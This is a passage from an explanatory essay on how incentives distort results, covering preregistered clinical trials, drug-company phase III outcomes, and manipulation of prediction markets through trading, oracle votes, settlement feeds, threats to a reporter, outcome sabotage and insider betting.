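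ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry created under a 1997 US law, makes some of this harder because researchers must name in advance their *primary outcome*, the main result they will judge the treatment by. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward.

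The researchers registered all 25 of the later trials before publishing and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, nearly half of the later trials might have looked successful, not far from the earlier rate.

Since registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in this sample, anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several possibilities:

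- Later trials might have compared drugs with stronger alternatives. But about the same proportion used a placebo in both periods, 60% before and 64% after.
- Journals might have become more willing to publish disappointing results. But researchers published nearly all trials of this size anyway.
- Drug companies might have become less involved. But they contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed the results in a favourable direction.
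- Companies might have been running out of effective new drugs. But nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.
- Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for any added treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin accepted that this could explain some of the trend.
- The institute itself took part in designing and running most of the later trials, and that may have made them more rigorous in other ways.

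A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the drop either. Judging by their list, more than half of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the rate of heart attacks. Most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. But among trials that mainly counted such events, roughly 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

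Kaplan and Irvin didn't claim that registration caused the change. The twelve trials with benefits on other outcomes are the best evidence that registration contributed, because they show how many results researchers could have promoted. Registration probably has a smaller effect elsewhere, since the sponsorship advantage in the psychiatric drug trials Oostrom studied shrank but didn't disappear after journals began to require it.

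### Do drug companies distort more as the stakes rise?

Drug development also allows a more direct test, because the stakes rise from Phase II to Phase III. Phase II trials are usually small and help a company decide whether to continue. Phase III trials are larger, and regulators rely mainly on them to decide whether to approve a drug. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, collected 12,621 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,977 Phase II and Phase III trials from ClinicalTrials.gov.

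For universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside the drug industry, 34.7% of phase II results and 34.8% of phase III results were significant. For companies, the proportion rose from 45.7% to 70.6%. Distortion that grows with the stakes could explain this rise, but so could companies dropping drugs that do badly in phase II, since the drugs that reach phase III should then do better on average.

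To separate the two explanations, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a drug's phase II results affected its chance of continuing and worked out how many significant phase III results this selection would produce. For the ten largest companies, the proportion of significant results rose by 21.9 percentage points between phases, and selection explained all but 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. For smaller companies, the proportion rose by 25.8 points, and selection left 18.4 unexplained. Smaller companies took more drugs with weak phase II results into phase III but reported about as many successes.

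Distortion may not account for all of the unexplained part. The calculation assumes a drug will do about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial, but larger trials detect real effects more often. The true excess could also be greater than 18 points, since some drugs continue because they were lucky in phase II, and their results should get worse.

Two other findings point toward distortion by small companies. The number of their phase III results jumped at the 5% significance threshold, as it would if they held back some trials that just missed it. These irregularities appeared in primary outcomes, while secondary outcomes, which matter much less for approval, showed no meaningful jump and a much smaller rise between phases.

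Adda and colleagues found no sign of widespread manipulation, though. The registry had no spike of results just past the threshold, which researchers have often found in academic journals. The largest companies showed little unexplained excess, even though they face enormous stakes in phase III. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may have more to gain from a misleading result and less reputation to lose if someone exposes it. If so, distortion depends on what a company could gain compared with what it could lose, and a large company's potential losses also grow with its success.

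## Do manipulators make prediction market prices less accurate?

People can earn money in a *prediction market* by correcting a misleading price, whereas nobody in Frankel and Kartik's models earns anything by showing that a score is misleading. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so observers read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Anyone with good reason to think the chance is 50% can bet against the event and expect to gain 10 cents per contract. *Price manipulation* is trading to move the price rather than to profit from being right, and it gives other traders a reason to push the price back.

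Economists disagree about how manipulators affect the accuracy of prediction market prices. In 2003, when US officials were planning a market in Middle Eastern political and military events, Joseph Stiglitz objected that traders could manipulate it. Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, argues that manipulators make prices more accurate.

### How a manipulator could improve the price

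*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, some traders know something about a contract's value and others trade for unrelated reasons. Dealers set the price based only on the total of everyone's orders. The manipulator has a target price and is worse off the further the actual price is from it.

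The other traders have only a rough idea of the manipulator's target. If they expect the manipulator to raise the price by 4 cents, they deduct 4 cents from the price the orders seem to imply. A push of 4 cents then leaves the price where it would have been anyway, a push of 7 cents leaves it 3 cents too high, and a push of 1 cent leaves it 3 cents too low. The manipulator's average target therefore has no effect on the price, just as a lender can subtract gaming from credit scores when every borrower games equally well.

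The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading moves the price. Like the noise in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, it also makes research more profitable, because informed traders can bet against it. More traders then pay for information, and their bets bring the price closer to the truth.

A simplified version gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that a contract's true value typically differs from its starting price by 20 cents, and that any trader can learn the true value for $20. Traders buy the research until one more of them would lose money by doing so:

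| Typical size of unpredictable trading | Traders who buy research | Total spent on research | Share of the uncertainty the price removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 contracts | 1 | $20 | 50% |
| 1,000 contracts | 4 | $80 | 80% |
| 3,000 contracts | 9 | $180 | 90% |
| 6,800 contracts | 16 | $320 | 94% |

If a manipulator's arrival triples unpredictable trading from 1,000 contracts to 3,000, research spending rises from $80 to $180, and the losses of the manipulator and other uninformed traders pay for all of it. Research spending grows more slowly than the distortion (its elasticity with respect to unpredictable trading is about 0.7), but the price still becomes more accurate because each informed trader also bets about twice as much. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the extra research only offsets the extra noise. One difference is that the traders in the example above don't mind risk.

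Hanson gave a less technical account in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was answering the journalist Matt Yglesias, who had argued that polluters would gladly lose money in a climate prediction market if that weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson agreed that a particular manipulative trade can move the price if other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. But he argued that the possibility of manipulation makes the price more accurate on average, across everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know. He added that this isn't guaranteed, since the theory makes assumptions and the experiments don't cover every case.

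### What the argument needs

The other traders must know that manipulators may be present, or they will mistake a manipulator's orders for information. They must also have enough money. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, points out that Hanson and Oprea's traders have no budget limits. In the simplified version, four informed traders typically bet 500 contracts each before the manipulator arrives. If they can't afford more and nobody joins them, tripling the unpredictable trading reduces the share of the uncertainty that the price removes from 80% to 31%. If five more informed traders arrive with the same limit, the share recovers only to 69%.

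A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly objected that Hanson's papers cover cases in which manipulators and traders have comparable amounts at stake, but that manipulators could have far more at stake if a government set policy by market prices. The reply was that speculators collectively have much more money than a California public employees' union. That is true, but only some speculators will notice any given market.

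Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) criticised an early version of the theory for assuming that traders don't mind risk. Hanson answered that he had in mind thin markets, where people bet little compared with their wealth. That defence is reasonable for small markets but gets weaker as the sums grow, even though large sums should help accuracy according to the theory.

The manipulator may also be the person who knows most. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, gives the example of a health agency that uses a market forecast of the flu season to decide how many vaccines to buy. A vaccine maker may have good information about the season, but it also profits from a high forecast. In the paper's model, two people trade once each, and the one with the outside interest goes first. If the second trader knows about that interest for certain,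 the vaccine maker can sometimes prove that it has real evidence of a bad season. It pushes the price so high, at its own expense, that a vaccine maker without such evidence wouldn't find it worth copying. The trade is a costly signal, like education in Spence's model. If the second trader only suspects an interest, and the interest could be large enough, no trade is convincing and some of what the vaccine maker knows never reaches the price. More research by other people could make up for the loss, but the model leaves that out.

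Siemroth offers a separate reason to expect large sums to make prices more accurate. In his model, traders start with opinions and can pay for better information. A trader with $5,000 to invest gains more from being right than a trader with $50, so richer traders do more research, and their bets also move the price more. Suppose an event is going to happen and traders' opinions cluster around 50%. Without research, the price is 50 cents. With research, it is 57 cents when every trader has 1 unit of money to invest and 87 cents when each has 5. If opinions cluster around 10% instead, the price rises from 19 cents without research to 22 and then 44 cents. Wealth reduces the error in both cases, but a price of 44 cents still implies that the event probably won't happen.

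The traders in Siemroth's model all want to make money. A rich manipulator's bets would carry the same extra weight as other rich traders' bets, but without the extra research. Siemroth notes that giving more weight to large stakes can backfire if the people who hold them start with worse opinions.

### Laboratory tests

Hanson, Oprea and Porter published an early test in 2006. The asset in their market paid one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest knew the second, so they could identify the payout only by combining their information. In some sessions, half of the traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. These traders tried to push the price up, but the others knew they would and accepted lower prices to compensate. Prices were as accurate as in the sessions without bonuses.

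The experiment in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea and colleagues, added observers who could watch the trading but not take part. Traders dealt in an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each received a hint that was right two times out of three. Observers guessed the asset's value from the trading. Some traders earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value unrelated to the true value. These manipulators tried to move prices, but observers guessed just as accurately as they did without manipulators.

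The manipulators in both experiments had fairly weak incentives. They paid for their own trading losses, and several of them shared the benefit of a distorted price, so each could leave the expense to the others, like the members of Olson's large groups. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed these limits. It used the same kind of hints but had one manipulator at a time, who knew the true value and didn't care about trading profits. The manipulator earned up to $12.50 a round, depending on how much money the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, and had 1,200 units of cash, a third of all the money in the market. Each of the eight ordinary traders had 300.

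This manipulator succeeded. Deck and colleagues compared each round's average price with the price that would have resulted if traders had pooled all their hints. The correlation was 0.69 in one session without manipulators, 0.59 in another where traders had more cash, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. In that last session, experienced forecasters did no better than chance, and beginners tended to bet on the wrong outcome.

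The manipulators also made money on their trades in almost 70% of their rounds, while ordinary traders lost 9% of their starting cash on average. In Hanson and Oprea's account, manipulators lose money to better-informed traders. In this experiment, nobody was better informed than the manipulator, and ordinary traders couldn't buy more hints, however profitable that would have been. Deck and colleagues designed it to favour the manipulator, and they ran only one session of eight traders with manipulators, so another group might have resisted manipulation better. But a company trading on its own sales or an official trading on a coming decision would have the same information advantage.

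Some information survived in the *bids* and *asks*, the offers to buy and sell that nobody had yet accepted. The manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but made only 22% of the offers. The balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still varied with the true value, and the forecasters who earned the most used it. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, also found that forecasters do better when they see every bid, ask and trade than when they see only a price summary. People who learn the price from a news report or a chatbot don't see the offers. Watching the offers may stop helping, though, since a manipulator who knows that observers watch them can post misleading ones.

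Deck and colleagues also found that traders made about 26 trades a round when a manipulator was active and 16 otherwise, and that prices stayed closer to 50 when a manipulator was active. An observer could treat heavy trading at a price near 50 as suspicious.

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, studied whether managers would base decisions on a market that someone might be manipulating. When manipulators were present, the managers used less of the information in the prices than they should have. Suspecting manipulation also led them to choose worse policies when nobody was manipulating the market. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism requires traders to know that manipulators may be present, but the same knowledge can make people who consult the price rely on it too little.

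### Attacks on election markets

Parties have long had a reason to influence the betting odds on US elections. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied the organised betting that took place in New York between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people bet $158 million (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. Newspapers printed the odds almost daily in the weeks before an election. Party operatives bet openly, and each side accused the other of placing fake bets to make its candidate look stronger. Prices moved after attempts to manipulate them but returned to near their earlier level within days.

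Rhode and Strumpf had trade-by-trade records of two later attacks, on the online exchange TradeSports in 2004. On 15 October a single trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in a few minutes. Within five minutes of the start of the attack, Rhode and Strumpf could no longer distinguish its effect from ordinary price movements. An attack a month earlier had lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes after the selling stopped.

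The October trader invested about $20,000 and would have lost a little over a tenth of it by buying the contracts back at once. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Time* covered the episode, and a full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the attack may have been worth the money to someone who wanted headlines, even though other traders undid it almost immediately.

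They also ran attacks on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, before the 2000 presidential election. Their random trades made up about 2% of total volume, and prices usually recovered within a few hours. In the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members urging them to buy its contracts, hoping to influence voters. This moved the price temporarily, according to earlier research described by Chen and colleagues.

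These cases probably make markets look more robust than they are, because people are more likely to notice clumsy attacks. Responding to rumours that the investor George Soros was behind the 2004 selling, Bayesian Investor argued that an experienced trader would have lowered the price patiently and more cheaply, not driven it from 55 to 10 in minutes. It is also hard to say how long an attack's effect lasted without knowing where the price would have gone otherwise.

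Rothschild and Sethi's study of the exchange Intrade before the 2012 presidential election shows how hard it is to identify a manipulator. One trader supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks and lost about $4 million. Romney's price stayed higher on Intrade than on the British exchange Betfair, as it would if the trader had successfully manipulated it, but a stubborn believer in Romney would have placed the same bets.

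In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about $30 million in bets on Donald Trump had moved the price on Polymarket, a large exchange that uses cryptocurrency. Many commentators suspected manipulation. The buyer was a French trader who said he had no political aim and had commissioned his own polls, which asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. Trump won, and the trader made tens of millions of dollars. His polling fits Siemroth's model, in which the richest traders do the most research. One election can't show whether the price before it was too high, but anyone who had dismissed the bets as manipulation would have ignored new information that the trader had paid for.

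### An experiment in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided the problem of the missing comparison by manipulating markets at random. They used Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency that they could convert into donations to charity, at 100 units to the dollar. In each of 817 markets they bet "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bet "no" until it fell by 5 points, or did nothing. Immediately afterwards, the average gap between the "yes" and "no" groups was about 10 points. It then closed slowly:

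| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the shock undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The small sums involved may explain much of the difference from earlier studies. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by 5 points. At a price near 50 cents, $2 buys about four contracts, so a trader who corrected the price could expect to make about ten cents. Hardly anyone would do research for that, so by Grossman and Stiglitz's argument the price should stay wrong.

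Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved prices by 4 points and spent about $16 a market. The results were similar. Prices may have recovered faster, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Traders reversed more of the shock in some of the original markets than in others. After a week, they had undone 33% of it in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the rest. The split by total volume was similar, with 31% undone in above-median markets and 19% in the rest. Traders had undone 47% of the shock on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that publishes its own probabilities, and 23% on other questions. Most of these differences are only weakly significant, and the one for total volume could easily be chance. The clearest difference was between markets with more and less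 trading in the previous 24 hours. Even among the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the shock had disappeared after a week.

In their model, corrections can be incomplete even when traders don't change their beliefs in response to the price. Eleven risk-averse traders hold beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When an outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents, the traders who think it is too high bet against it, but only until the extra risk isn't worth it, and the price settles at about 53 cents. If traders also treat the price as evidence and adjust their beliefs toward it, the price falls back even less, and if they defer to it completely, it stays at 55 cents. The price is much harder to move when all the traders already agree on 50%. An outside probability such as Metaculus's probably helps because it gives traders something other than the price to rely on.

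### Why small shocks may last longer

Other traders may conclude from a 5-point change that the buyer knows something, whereas few people would believe that Bush's chances had fallen by 44 points in three minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their shocks lasted partly because the new prices were plausible. They expect very large shocks to have less lasting effect than moderate ones, but they didn't test other sizes.

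Traders also profit more from correcting large errors. If each extra contract moves the price by the same amount, correcting an error four times as large takes four times as many contracts, and each earns four times as much on average. Correcting a 20-point error is therefore sixteen times as profitable as correcting a 5-point one. A manipulator who keeps the price 3 or 4 points too high gives others little reason to investigate. An error that small may matter in a close election, but it would rarely change a decision that depends on whether a probability is nearer 20% or 80%.

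Rasooly and Rozzi think their experiment understates how far someone could move a price, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the size of the bets.

### Do larger markets have more accurate prices?

The Manifold results suggest that busier markets resist manipulation better, but the study did not randomise the number of traders. Even the busiest markets in the sample were tiny, whereas about $7 billion changed hands on Polymarket in 2024. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that their own model predicts weaker resistance in very valuable markets. Moving such a market by 4 points takes much more money, so cautious traders would have to risk more to reverse the move. A very large bet might also look better informed, as the Polymarket trader's turned out to be. A randomised test at that scale would be costly.

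*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which one very rich bettor has a biased view. The bettor shifted the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's money, and the distortion lasted longer when other bettors followed the crowd or learned slowly. For example, suppose everyone else thinks the chance is 50% and the rich bettor bets as if it were 90%. With a tenth of the money, the bettor would move the price to about 54 cents. With a third, the share that Deck and colleagues gave their manipulators, the price would reach about 63 cents. If this pattern holds, a market becomes more resistant as it grows only if the manipulator's budget grows more slowly than the market.

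That budget depends on what people decide by looking at the price, and the value of those decisions can be very different from the amount bet. Suppose someone wants to keep a contract overpriced by 5 cents until the event is decided, and informed traders will sell 2 million contracts at that price. The manipulator has to buy them all and expects to lose $100,000. If the traders will sell 200 million contracts, the expected loss is $10 million. A vaccine maker hoping for a $50 million order would pay either amount, but a campaign wanting a day's headlines would probably pay only the first. If the order and the number of contracts both grew tenfold, the vaccine maker's choice would be the same.

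Accuracy improves with the stakes when the money traders have available to bet against errors grows faster than the value of the decisions that depend on the price. Presidential election markets probably come close to meeting this condition, since many people enjoy betting on them and few officials act on the odds. A market in next winter's flu cases could easily be the reverse, with few traders and a large government purchase depending on the price. Subsidising such a market would attract more research, but accurate flu forecasts are a public good, so people can benefit from them without helping to pay the subsidy.

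Deep markets also let a trader build a position large enough to make it worthwhile to bribe or threaten whoever decides the outcome.

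## What happens when large bets depend on how a question is settled?

Traders who bet against a manipulator make money only if the contract settles correctly. Suppose a contract on an event that hasn't happened is trading at 60 cents. Someone who bets against the event gains 60 cents if the market settles correctly and loses 40 cents if it settles as though the event had happened. A trader who expects a false settlement should therefore buy, which pushes the price further from the truth.

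*Settlement manipulation* means changing the report, data feed or vote that decides which side of a bet gets paid. *Outcome manipulation* means changing the event itself. Both become more rewarding as the bets grow, and other traders can't undo either by trading.

### How Polymarket settles a bet

A market's *oracle* is the person, data source or voting system that tells it what happened. Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), decides results itself. Polymarket reads some results, such as cryptocurrency prices, from automatic data feeds. For most other questions it uses UMA, a system in which people who own a cryptocurrency token of the same name vote on disputed answers. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the steps from blockchain records:

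1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond. UMA can restrict proposals to an approved list of people.
2. Other people have a fixed time, usually about two hours, to challenge the answer by putting down a bond of their own. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. The first challenge cancels the proposal, and the process starts again.
4. If someone challenges the second proposal too, the question can go to a vote of people who have locked up, or *staked*, their UMA tokens. More tokens mean more votes.
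5. The voters can choose yes, no, an even split, or "too early", which restarts the process.

The bond is typically $750, however much people have bet, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. Someone who would gain $1 million from a false answer could profitably propose one even if there were only a one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody objected. But the traders who would lose that $1 million have good reason to post $750 to object, and a bigger market usually has more of them, so correction at this stage probably grows with the stakes. However, a trader can also object to a correct answer, and two failed objections, costing about $1,500, can be enough to put the question to the token holders.

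Disputes are rare, and most seem innocent. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. Liu and colleagues, whose dataset covers different records, classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", which usually means that someone proposed an answer too soon. These figures don't include false answers that nobody challenged. They also count every contract equally, although one false settlement of a $100 million contract costs more than a thousand false settlements of $10,000 contracts.

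### The security condition

A vote is safe from a profit-seeking attacker if corrupting it costs more than the attacker would gain. Liu and colleagues express this as

α × *W* ≥ π

where *W* is the value of the tokens staked on the vote, α (alpha) is the share of them needed to decide it, and π (pi) is the most that anyone could gain from a false result. In UMA's case α is 65%. The condition assumes that attackers lose all the tokens they vote with.

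UMA doesn't confiscate the tokens of a majority that votes for a falsehood, because its rules treat the winning vote as the right answer. Its protection against a corrupt vote is that people would then trust the token less, so the attacker's tokens would lose value. That loss doesn't depend on the size of the bet.

Suppose voters have staked tokens worth $50 million, so an attacker needs $32.5 million of them. Once the true result is clear, the attacker buys half of the contracts on the losing side at 2 cents each. After a false settlement, each one pays $1.

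| Value of bets outstanding | Attacker's gain | Loss if the tokens fall by a fifth | Loss if the system confiscates the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.49 million | $6.5 million | $32.5 million |
| $10 million | $4.9 million | $6.5 million | $32.5 million |
| $20 million | $9.8 million | $6.5 million | $32.5 million |
| $100 million | $49 million | $6.5 million | $32.5 million |

The attack becomes profitable at about $13 million of bets if the tokens lose a fifth of their value, and at about $66 million if the system confiscates them. The gain grows in proportion to the bets, while the cost stays the same unless the token price also rises. An attacker can also use the same tokens in several votes. Corrupting ten $10 million contracts at once would bring in $49 million for the same $6.5 million loss, although none of them would be worth attacking alone.

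Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 challenged Polymarket contracts, comparing the bets outstanding on each with the tokens staked at the time. In 24 of them, the possible gain was larger than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. The comparison overstates the gain, since nobody can buy every losing contract, but it also overstates the cost, since attackers keep their tokens. The number worth attacking could therefore be higher or lower than 24.

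Liu and colleagues propose that the amount voters stake should grow with the amount bet. Voters would commit tokens to a particular contract, and the vote would go ahead only if those tokens were worth at least π/α, or about $15.4 million for a contract with $10 million outstanding. A second, more trusted authority could then review the result, confiscate tokens from anyone who had voted for a false answer, and use them to compensate traders. Using past data, they estimated that rewards of no more than about $120 per contract would attract enough voters for 99% of the contracts the system could cover, if checking an answer costs a voter about $1.

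The guarantee depends on the reviewers catching every corrupt vote, so on a large enough contract the reviewers would be worth bribing. It also requires a clear right answer. Polymarket traders have fought over whether clothes worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, counted as a suit, and a larger stake wouldn't help resolve that dispute.

### A vote and a reporter

In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments hadn't reached a qualifying agreement (they signed one on 30 April), but someone proposed settling the contract as "yes". Others challenged the proposal, but holders of UMA tokens voted to approve it anyway. Polymarket called the vote an unprecedented "governance attack" by a large holder, but gave no refunds.

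According to press reports, that holder cast about a quarter of the votes, far less than 65%, so other voters must have chosen "yes" too. Some may have misread the rules. But UMA also takes a small part of the stake of people who vote with the minority, which gives voters a reason to side with whoever they expect to win. If a large holder can sway other voters this way, corrupting a vote costs less than the table suggests.

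A year later, some bettors tried to change the evidence instead. On 10 March 2026, during the war between Iran and Israel, a missile exploded in a forest near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. The Times of Israel's military correspondent, Emanuel Fabian, reported that it had hit an open area and hurt nobody. A Polymarket contract paid people who had bet "yes" if Iran struck Israel that day, but its rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. People who had bet "no" therefore wanted Fabian to write that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen.

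Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, described how polite requests for a correction turned into threats. Someone circulated a fake email in which Fabian appeared to agree to the correction. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian to change the report. A man calling himself Haim wrote that he would lose $900,000 and that "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings, and also offered to end the matter "with money in your pocket". Fabian did not change the report and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

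Reports of the stakes vary widely because they measure different things. Fabian wrote that people had wagered more than $14 million on 10 March, and other reports gave more than $23 million. Such totals normally count every trade, including repeated sales of the same contract, and keep rising while a market is open, which probably explains the difference. The money at stake was smaller, about $200,000 at the end of 10 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Bettors then wagered another $7 million while token holders debated the answer. One trader would have won $1.6 million from a "yes" and two others about $400,000 each from a "no".

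Most of the betting therefore came after the explosion, and the newcomers were betting on how the token holders would vote. The price still favoured "yes" nearly a week later, so the threats don't seem to have moved it much. But the case shows a cheaper way to attack a market than buying tokens, which is to threaten the people whose reports the voters rely on. A large stake of tokens does nothing to protect those people. Fabian told reporters that he had considered making the change because the detail "doesn't really matter", but then decided that the bettors would only come back with more demands.

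### Pushing the price that settles a contract

Automatic data feeds remove the voters and reporters, but traders can still move the number in the feed. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Each paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of the five minutes as at the start, according to a feed that combined prices from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined trading on Binance, the largest of those exchanges, in the last ten seconds before each contract settled.

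After the launch, net buying or selling in those ten seconds was about 50% larger than before. When the contract was close to even, so that a small push could decide it, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in other cases. About a quarter of the price move in those close cases also reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news would have moved the price permanently.

Dai and colleagues then examined the 10% of five-minute periods with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600 periods. When the market gave one side a 90 to 100% chance just before the end, that side lost 1% of the time in ordinary periods, but 34% of the time in unusual periods when the late trading went against it. Hedging, or trading in one market to protect against losses in another, can't explain this result, because a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to protect.

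Out of about 243,000 wallets (blockchain trading accounts), they identified 821 that made money in the unusual periods. Those wallets gained $8.2 million over two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Because the wallets were chosen for their profits, they were bound to look successful, and their gains don't prove intent. But the same wallets only broke even the rest of the time, which would be odd if they were just good at predicting Bitcoin.

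In the researchers' model, the manipulation also made Bitcoin's own price less informative, because other traders learn less from every last-second order when some come from manipulators. In Hanson and Oprea's model, manipulators improve prices because informed traders have time to bet against them. A push in the last few seconds leaves no time for that.

Two changes to the contract's design reduce the problem. A longer contract gives the price more time to move away from the threshold, so a push is less likely to decide the result. In Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, last-second trading rose by only about 7%. Averaging the final price also helps, because a push that raises the price by $60 for ten seconds raises a 60-second average by only $10.

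Polymarket adopted averaging in August 2026, weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets identified by the same method made $7.4 million in the unusual periods, and in the 79 days after it they made $8,000. Manipulators could have switched to new wallets, but the last-second trading pattern largely disappeared as well. A published study and a small rule change ended most of a multimillion-dollar scheme, so stopping manipulation doesn't always take a budget as large as the manipulators'.

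### Changing the event itself

In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen modelled a company whose employees bet on something they can influence, such as whether a project will finish on time.

In a simplified version, an employee can lower the chance of finishing on time by *d* percentage points at a personal cost of *d*² dollars. An employee who has bet 1,000 contracts on "late" expects to gain $10 for each point, so the most profitable choice is to lower the chance by 5 points, at a cost of $25. With 10,000 contracts, it is to lower the chance by 50 points, at a cost of $2,500. A bet ten times as large therefore leads the employee to spend a hundred times as much on sabotage, an elasticity of 2.

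When people bet on whether a project will finish on time, every bet that it will be late is matched by a bet that it won't, so employees who bet on "on time" have an equal reason to work harder. If helping were as easy as sabotage and everyone could influence the project, the two efforts would cancel out. In practice, delaying a project is usually easier than speeding it up, and many bettors are outsiders who can't affect the result. Traders who expect sabotage will lower the price of the "on time" contract, which makes the price accurate but doesn't help the project.

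In at least one clear but minor public case, someone decided the outcome of bets he knew about. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by taking a few seconds to read out a list of words that people had bet would or wouldn't come up. He said openly that he had been following the market. People had bet less than $100,000, and there is no sign that he had bet himself. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the CFTC has since warned that bets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event carry a higher risk of manipulation, which platforms must address before offering them.

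Manipulation would be harder to prove in larger cases, because a politician or an executive can usually give another reason for a decision. Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races, but a bet alone doesn't show that a candidate tried to change the result.

### Trading on inside information

Insiders who know a result in advance can profit without changing anything. In January 2026, hours before US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a Polymarket user bet that he would lose power and won about $400,000. Prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, over the bet, and he pleaded not guilty. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reported that in May prosecutors charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million from confidential information about what people were searching for. Israel had earlier indicted a reservist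 and a civilian for using classified information to bet on the country's war with Iran.

Unlike the kinds of manipulation described above, bets like these move the price toward the truth. When a price jumps from 10 to 50 cents, everyone who sees it learns that something is about to happen. But such a jump may also have warned Maduro. A more accurate price can also be worthless. Bettors on Kalshi seemed to know who had won the television show *Survivor*, which had been filmed months earlier, and the audience gained nothing from learning the result early. As in Hirshleifer's corn example, the informed traders gained only what other people lost.

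Insiders can also make a market less accurate over time. Traders who expect to lose to insiders will bet less or stop betting, and outsiders profit less from research when someone else already knows the answer. The market would then have fewer informed traders on questions that no insider can answer, such as the number of flu cases next winter.

US law is more lenient about inside information in prediction markets than in the stock market. Under the CFTC's Rule 180.1, trading on information others don't have is generally illegal only if the trader obtained it by deception or used it in breach of a duty to its source (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*). A company can therefore generally trade on its own plans, as farmers and oil producers do. Levin and colleagues treat trading on an event one can influence as a separate risk, and note that some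 exchanges ban more than the law does.

### Has policing kept up with the money?

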